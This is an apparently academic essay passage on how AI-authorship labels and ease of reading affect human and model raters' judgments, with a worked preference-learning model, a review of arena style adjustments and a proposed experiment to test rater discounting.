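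In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared labels on true and invented text. The 81 participants each read three short academic summaries, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated how factual each was from 0 to 10. One summary had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had a sidebar showing how many of its claims the researchers presented as verified. The invented summaries matched the true ones in length, tone and apparent scholarship.

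| What accompanied the summary | Invented summaries | True summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Sidebar on verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Without a label, participants couldn't tell the invented summaries from the true ones, and some said they had gone by how well the text was written. With the banner, ratings of invented summaries fell and ratings of true ones rose. The researchers describe a "transparency penalty", in which readers distrust accurate text because of an AI label, but the ratings of true summaries in their study don't show one. The ratings don't fit discounting either, which should have lowered both by about the same amount if the two kinds of summary were equally easy to read.

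The design is too weak to support either conclusion, because the summaries with and without the banner were different texts. The invented summary with the banner was about quantum computing, while the invented summaries without a label were about silk and matcha. For true summaries, the topics were reversed. The apparent effect of the banner could therefore come entirely from the topics.

### Whether "an AI wrote this" explains the ease

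An AI label should prompt discounting only in readers who think AI makes text easy to read, and many may think the opposite. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model, and found the human text easier to read only about 30 percent of the time. Yet they tended to assume the more readable text was human. *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024) reports a similar mistake about summaries of scientific papers. Participants were more likely to credit a person with GPT's summaries than with the scientists' own, and the researchers concluded that people see complexity as more typical of AI.

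Some readers expect AI prose to be hard to read. If they find a text easy despite its AI label, the attribution account predicts augmentation, so they should think better of the text. These studies used older models, and people may since have learned that models write smoothly. But a label experiment can't show whether readers had any reason to discount unless it asks what they expect of AI prose.

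A reader who expects smooth prose from a model may still see no reason to correct for it, since a clear text is clear even if a model wrote it. The rater with the dough answers has a reason to discount only the ease that comes from her week's reading, and knowing that an AI wrote the answers doesn't help her identify that ease.

### Changing the ease or the explanation

Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, came closest to varying both processing ease and the explanation available for it. They asked people with research expertise to edit abstracts for a hypothetical conference, with incentives for careful work. Some edited a human-written abstract and others a model-written abstract of the same research. The researchers told half of all the editors the source. Separate experts then accepted or rejected the edited abstracts without knowing their source.

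Editors who didn't know the source changed the human abstracts more than the model's, often because the model's seemed more readable. When they knew the source, they changed both about equally, mainly because they edited the human abstracts less. Knowing the source had only minor effects on how they treated the model's abstracts, whereas discounting would have made them less impressed by the model's smooth prose and led them to edit it more. The reviewers accepted both kinds at similar rates.

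This result is weak evidence against discounting. Editing isn't the same as rating, and the human and model abstracts differed in more than readability. The researchers also told editors who had written the abstract but didn't suggest that this was why it read well.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, varied readability but not the explanation. They showed 306 participants texts beside translations from a system called TransLingo. Some were a model's attempt at a readable translation, and others were revisions the researchers had made to keep more of the original. For simple stories, participants rated the more faithful versions higher. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, they showed no reliable preference.

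The more readable version therefore never gained a clear advantage. It may also have lost some of the content, so that the loss in merit offset the gain in ease. Participants may also have discounted the ease because they knew that a machine had produced every translation. To distinguish these explanations, a study would need a group who believed that a person had translated the same texts.

A brief search found no experiment that varies both how easy a model's text is to read and what readers believe made it easy. One may exist, but each study here varies at most one of these.

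### When raters read the style as competence

If the learning account is right, recognising a model's style could also raise ratings. Suppose a rater spends months checking answers to factual questions and finds that the smooth, well-organised ones are right more often, because the more capable models also write better. She would then learn to treat the style as a sign of a good model, and trust a new answer more when she recognises it.

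If a weaker model then learned to imitate the style without becoming more accurate, she would trust it too much until she found enough mistakes to change her mind.

Some evidence supports the idea that readers infer competence from ease. In *From Complexity to Clarity*, people generally thought better of the writers of scientific summaries when the text was simple. In Akpinar and colleagues' study of research abstracts, one reader took the clarity of a model's abstract as a sign of a skilled person, praising it as the work of "a well educated researcher". A rater might similarly credit a skilled model.

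Akpinar and colleagues also studied what happens when readers know a model was involved. Participants read three versions of abstracts: one by the paper's authors, one by a model, and the authors' version edited by a model. The researchers told about half the participants which version was which and left the others to guess.

The guessers had no significant preference among the three versions, but the informed group chose the edited one 55 percent of the time. Some participants explained their preference by saying that the model had made the writing clearer. The table shows the average clarity ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2.

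| Version of the abstract | Readers guessing the source | Readers who knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' own | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| A model's edit of the authors' version | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| Entirely by a model | 0.81 | 1.04 |

Discounting predicts that readers who know a model smoothed the prose will give the smoothness less weight. The informed readers here seem to have given the edited version more credit. But the two groups were different people, and the informed group rated all three versions as clearer, so some of the increase is unrelated to the model's editing. The informed readers may also have preferred the edited version because they approve of people and models working together, whatever they thought of the prose.

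The researchers conclude that readers trust abstracts more when they know how much a model was involved, even if it wrote the whole text. Their estimates support this for human abstracts (0.38 for readers who guessed and 0.78 for informed readers) and edited ones (0.28 and 0.83). For abstracts written entirely by a model, trust hardly differed (0.51 and 0.54).

We learn less from the guessers' beliefs about authorship. Their trust did not vary significantly with who they thought had written an abstract, and they rated abstracts they credited to a model about as clear (0.59) as those they credited to a person (0.53). These results are weak evidence against a penalty for AI writing, because the guessers credited only 10 of 98 abstracts entirely to a model. They may also have guessed the author from the quality of the writing, as poetry readers seem to do when they credit the poems they like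 to people.

Taking a style as a sign of competence would raise ratings and discounting its ease would lower them, so a study could find no average effect even if both were happening. In Todasco and Cesare's study, the effects for AI enthusiasts and sceptics nearly cancelled out in a similar way. To separate the two reactions, researchers could include answers that are in the recognised style but hard to follow, perhaps because the subject is difficult. A rater who trusts the style should still rate these answers higher than if she didn't recognise it, while a rater who discounts has no extra ease to discount.

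### Model judges

Language models used to judge text also tend to favour predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2024 finding by Wataoka and colleagues that model judges score text higher than people do when the judge finds it easy to predict. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between product descriptions by people and by models. Each model chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for human judges, and the models showed no detectable extra preference for their own writing. Training may not create this taste, since Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated that it moved story judges towards the more predictable story by less than one percentage point, though their data are consistent with a shift of up to about five. Labels and instructions may affect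 models differently from people, because there is no evidence that a model judges by a feeling of ease whose cause it could reconsider. Labels can still have large effects. Haverals and Martin's 13 model judges chose GPT-4's passages 29.8 percent of the time with the right names and 64.1 percent with swapped ones, a much bigger shift than in people, although the three models that Nahar and colleagues tested on fallacies hardly changed. Discounting doesn't seem to explain the shift. When Haverals and Martin swapped the names for a larger set of model judges, the judges' arguments about clarity switched to favouring the other passage in only 9.0 percent of cases, compared with 30.1 percent for arguments about following the rules of a style. If the judges were discounting ease, their views on clarity should have changed the most. The judges wrote these arguments after choosing, so the arguments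 may not show how they decided, but the pattern fits better with Haverals and Martin's suggestion that models learn to associate AI writing with criticism during training.

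## What discounting would do to preference data, and how to test for it

Developers have reason to care whether raters discount a style if discounting changes which answers win. A small model of choice shows how much it could change. Suppose the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

P(A wins) = s(dq + b × df)

Here dq is how much better A is than B, df is how much easier A is to read, and b is the weight the rater gives to ease. The logistic function s turns the sum dq + b·df into the probability that the rater prefers A. A sum of 0 gives 50 percent, and larger sums give higher probabilities. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a term for ease added.

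In an invented example, answer A is worse (dq = −0.4) but easier to process (b × df = 0.8). The sum is 0.4, so A wins about 60 percent of the time. A rater who fully discounts the ease drops the second term, which leaves −0.4, and picks A about 40 percent of the time.

| Who discounts | Worse, easier answer wins | Reward difference learned | Share of outputs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | +0.40 | 88% |
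| A quarter of raters, fully | 55% | +0.20 | 73% |
| Half of raters, fully | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Everyone, fully | 40% | −0.40 | 12% |
| Everyone, overcorrecting to b × df = −0.4 | 31% | −0.80 | 2% |

The third column is the reward difference that a model fitted to the pooled choices would learn, which is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. The last column uses the formula for the optimum of training, assuming that the untrained model is equally likely to write either answer and that the penalty for departing from the untrained model (β) is 0.2. Training magnifies small differences in reward, so a 60 percent win rate becomes an 88 percent share of what the trained model writes.

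A's average chance of being chosen is 60 percent with a rater who doesn't discount and 40 percent with one who does, so its advantage disappears when half the raters discount. The reward model then learns that the two answers are equally good. It learns the true difference of −0.4 only if everyone discounts.

The figure of one half depends on the example. If ease were worth 0.5 instead of 0.8, a fifth of raters would have to discount to bring A down to an even chance, and if it were worth 1.6, nearly three quarters would. When two answers are equally good, the easier one keeps some advantage until every rater discounts. Overcorrection has the same effect with fewer raters. In the original example, about a third overcorrecting would cancel out the rest.

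An ease advantage of 0.8 is large. Zhang and colleagues' estimates of typicality bias imply that one answer's average log-probability per token would have to be 1.2 to 1.4 higher than the other's to produce it. The story pairs that Nik Khah and Bahreini gave their judges differed by only 0.30 to 0.45 on average, so most pairs would probably have a smaller ease advantage.

The reward model also cannot represent the disagreement between raters who discount and raters who don't. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning combines such hidden differences by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reaches the same result for unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, and adds that post-training then shifts the model towards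 answers with higher Borda scores. If a quarter of raters discounted ease, the reward model would therefore learn a slightly smaller bonus for ease everywhere, and its scores would not show that only a minority had discounted it.

### Why a penalty on authorship cancels

Some raters may simply think less of an answer because a model wrote it. If that costs an answer p, the model of choice becomes

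P(A wins) = s(dq + b × df − p_A + p_B)

When one model wrote both answers, the penalties for disliking that model are equal and cancel. Raters who strongly dislike the model would still pick A 60 percent of the time, so the preference data would look the same as if they had no opinion of it. Discounting still affects preferences because it changes b, which multiplies the difference in ease between the answers.

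Earlier experiments with authorship labels provide little evidence about preference data that compare two outputs of one model, even where the labels lowered ratings. A label could make a rater judge both outputs more harshly without changing which one she prefers.

Discounting also has no effect on a rater's choices if she takes the same amount off both answers, for example because she thinks the house style adds about a point of ease to any answer. Her choices shift only if she attributes more ease to the style in the easier answer. A penalty can still affect choices between two answers from the same model if it grows with how formulaic each answer looks. This would happen if, as Haverals and Martin suggest, readers see convention as formula when a machine wrote the text. Choices alone would not be enough to distinguish this effect from discounting.

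A general dislike of AI writing also cancels out when the two answers come from different models. Only a dislike of one particular model can affect the comparison, and only if the rater can tell which answer that model wrote.

### What raters and voters hear about style

Public arenas are websites where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena, the largest, reveals the models' names only after the vote and doesn't count votes from people who already knew the names, according to its *FAQ*. The page explains how Arena adjusts its rankings for style but doesn't advise voters on how to treat style when they vote.

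The adjustment has the same form as the ease term above. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added the differences in length and formatting between two answers to the Bradley-Terry regression, so that a model no longer gets credit for wins due to them. Length had the largest effect. Their analysis is observational, and they note that longer answers may really be better. They hope to run randomised trials. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another arena that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

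Loading time can cause ease or irritation that has nothing to do with the text. In *compar:IA*, a description of the French government's arena, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) suggest that voters may see faster responses as more fluent or reliable. They also list answer style among the possible biases, and say that many such effects reflect human judgment and are hard to eliminate while collecting votes. They publish the data so that others can correct for these effects later.

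Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, did so with 137,293 French votes from that arena. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11 percent higher odds of winning, and the same increase in vocabulary variety with 17 percent higher odds. Of the three readability scores, which are the nearest thing in the data to processing ease, two had no significant link with winning and the third had a small one. But these formulas measure things like word and sentence length, and a voter who has read one model's prose for months may find its long sentences easy.

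Their adjusted ranking moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with external benchmarks did not show that it measured ability better than the raw ranking. They also warn that adjusting for length can remove a real sign of quality along with the bias. Discounting by raters carries the same risk.

Arena has found a bias that looks much like the dough rater's. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that models from the same organisation as the earlier replies had an advantage in these battles, which Arena now removes with an extra term in the regression. Voters had just been reading that organisation's prose, so an answer from another of its models should have been easier to process. There are also more ordinary explanations. People may have been chatting with that organisation's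 model because they like how it writes, or a model may be better at continuing a conversation begun by another model from the same organisation. Arena's correction removes the advantage whichever explanation is true.

Arena can't supply the same-model test, though, because it filters out the rare battles in which a model faces itself.

Published instructions to paid raters mostly either don't address ease or encourage raters to reward it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which response they would prefer to receive, without telling them to favour the more personalised one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which altered the structure, jargon, length and flattery of answers, told raters to pay close attention to "content and formatting". The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) stress established code styles, including readability, for comparing answers about code.

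The closest thing to an instruction to discount comes from a study of images. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators chose the image that better matched a description. The researchers told them not to prefer an image for being more common, realistic, pleasing or prototypical unless the description called for it, but didn't explain why a typical image might appeal to them. They were checking that the right choices were clear to people, so the study doesn't show whether the instruction affected the annotators' choices.

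None of these sources contains an instruction telling raters that a style reads smoothly regardless of content. Companies keep most of their rating guidelines private, so such an instruction may still exist.

### An experiment that could decide

The simplest test would show raters the same content in two wordings, side by side, and ask which is better. It would also give the purpose away. A better version starts with two different answers, P and Q, to each question, and writes each of them in an easy and a hard wording with the same content and length. Half the raters see the easy P beside the hard Q, and the other half see the hard P beside the easy Q. Then

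log-odds that P wins when P is easy = dq + b × df

log-odds that P wins when Q is easy = dq − b × df

Half the difference between the two log-odds is the effect of ease, and half their sum is the difference in quality. In the earlier example, P would win 60 percent of the time when it was the easy one and 23 percent when it was the hard one. The log-odds are 0.4 and −1.2, which recover the example's values of 0.8 for ease and −0.4 for quality. The calculation assumes that both answers gain equally from the easier wording.

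The researchers would cross this with two other factors. The first is the explanation, which appears with every pair because people seem to need the rival cause in mind while they judge:

- no explanation;
- a label saying that a language model wrote the answer;
- a statement that answers in this style read smoothly whatever their content.

The second factor is the kind of pair. In same-model pairs, one model wrote both answers, and the label or statement applies to both. In mixed pairs, a person wrote one answer and a model wrote the other, and the label or statement appears beside only the model's answer. Because the texts would differ between the two kinds of pair, explanations can be safely compared only within each kind.

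Some raters would choose between answers, and others would score the answers one at a time for felt ease, liking or quality. Each group of scorers should rate only one of these three, because in Weisbuch and Mackie's experiment, once people had made one judgment, ease no longer seemed to affect the next.

The test could collect scores the way Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) did in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. Their raters moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing a number, after an opening trial that identified people who preferred a nonsensical answer to a coherent one. Raters gave longer answers higher scores and slightly favoured whichever answer came second, so the test needs to match the lengths of the answers and vary their order.

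### What each view predicts

Suppose P and Q are equally good and easier wording is worth 0.4, so the easier answer wins 60 percent of the time without an explanation. Suppose also that a dislike of model authorship counts 0.4 against a model's answer. The table gives the predicted share of choices for the easier answer. In the mixed pairs shown, the model wrote the easier answer.

| If this is right | Same model, label | Mixed pair, label | Same model, style statement | Liking for the easier answer after the statement |
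|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease is a neutral feeling that people assign to a cause | 60% | 60% | 50% | No advantage left |
| Ease is pleasant, and people can correct for its source | 60% | 60% | 50% | Advantage remains |
| Ease is pleasant, and people can't correct for it | 60% | 60% | 60% | Advantage remains |
| Ease is a learned cue to quality | 60% | 60% | Between 50% and 60% | Follows the quality scores |
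| Raters only dislike model authorship | 60% | 50% | 60% | Advantage remains |

The learning account predicts a range of results because a short lesson seems to weaken an established habit without always removing it. Raters who have learned to see the style as a sign of a capable model might also choose the labelled answer *more* often in mixed pairs.

The first two columns of predictions assume that raters don't expect models to write smoothly. If raters do expect it, the label alone could lower the figure in same-model pairs as well, so researchers should ask raters about this after their last choice.

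Mixed pairs in which the person wrote the easier answer provide a second check. A dislike of model authorship would help the easier answer here, raising its win rate from about 60 percent to 69 percent with the label. Discounting would leave the rate at about 60 percent, because the statement doesn't concern the person's prose.

A liking rating is the weakest measure, since it can mean either pleasure or approval. Recording cheek muscle activity would be less ambiguous, but it is hard to do with hundreds of raters working at home.

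### How many choices it would take

To detect a fall from 60 to 50 percent, with an 80 percent chance of finding it and the usual 5 percent threshold, the number of choices in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

Three explanations and two kinds of pair make six conditions, which need at least about 2,300 choices in total. If the statement persuades only half the raters, the easier answer's share of choices falls to 55 percent, and detecting that drop takes about 1,530 choices per condition. Showing that the statement works differently in same-model and mixed pairs takes about twice the original number per condition, because the test compares two differences.

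The formula also requires independent choices, but choices by the same rater are correlated. If that correlation is 0.05 because raters differ modestly in how much ease sways them, the number of choices needed roughly doubles to 750 per condition, or 38 people making twenty choices each. Nobody has measured this correlation for ease, so a pilot should estimate it first.

Having the same people judge the pairs before and after they read the statement would save money, but people often change their choices when they judge a pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten of its participants judge the same pairs again after three days, and they preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time across 75 comparisons. If every pair were equally clear-cut, that would mean people pick their favourite about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was 58.6 percent for pairs where they had called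 one answer only slightly better. About a third of choices would therefore change after the statement even if nobody believed it, so a control group would also have to judge everything twice.

Scores for single answers are noisy too. Broukhim and colleagues found that one rater's scores for text had a reliability of .24, on a scale where 1 means all the variation comes from real differences between answers. Averaging about nine raters raised it to .74. Nine raters per answer would be a sensible minimum for each of felt ease, liking and quality.

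### What could go wrong

Telling raters that a style reads smoothly whatever its content comes close to telling them which answer to pick. A rater who wants to be helpful could choose the clumsier answer without reassessing either one. Psychologists call this a *demand effect*, and mixed pairs help to detect it. If raters begin to reject the easier-to-read answer even when a person wrote it and the statement doesn't apply to it, they are treating the statement as a hint. Another group could read a warning of the same length that is unrelated to ease, as one group did in Fang and colleagues' study of the camera advertisement.

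An average can hide overcorrection. If half the raters ignore the statement and the other half overcorrect by the same amount, their rates of 60 and 40 percent average to 50, the same as if everyone discounted perfectly. Individual records can show the difference. With twenty choices each, the rates of raters who all discount perfectly would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. In the divided group, the standard deviation would be about 15 points.

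The more serious risk is that raters mark down clarity that readers rightly value. A wording may be easier to read because it puts the cause before the effect, and a rater who has learned to distrust smoothness will mark it down anyway. *JudgmentBench* (2026) ran into the same problem with length. It regenerated the weaker answer in 300 pairs so that the originally longer answer became the shorter one, and had returning annotators judge the pairs again. It estimates that about 66 percent of the annotators' original above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. The paper doesn't call all of this bias, since a longer answer may be better because of what the extra words contain. Telling annotators to ignore length could have discarded some of their good judgment.

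Two checks would catch this before anyone used the instruction on real data. In the first, separate readers answer a few questions about each answer's content. If they understand the dough better after the easy wording, preferring it is not a mistake, and raters who discount it fully are discounting too much. The second adapts a test that Nik Khah and Bahreini used to check whether model judges could do their job. They paired each story with a copy whose words were in random order, and a judge passed if it chose the intact story at least 80 percent of the time. People would rarely fail that test, but researchers could pair a clear explanation with a copy whose steps are out of order. If raters who have read the statement choose the disordered copy more often than other raters do, the instruction has made them suspicious of good writing. A model trained on their preferences would learn to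 write worse.

Even with these checks, the experiment manipulates ease through wording, so it can't reproduce the dough rater's situation, in which some of the ease came from what she had read that week. To test that, researchers would have to keep the texts the same and vary what raters read beforehand. Half the raters would spend an hour reading answers in one model's style, and the other half would read answers in another's. Then everyone would judge the same pairs, each with one answer in each style. If recent reading creates ease, each group should lean towards the style it has been reading. Telling raters the cause ("you have just read forty answers like this one") should then remove that lean without changing any preference the two groups share. An hour may be too short to build up the familiarity of a week, in which case there would be no lean to remove.
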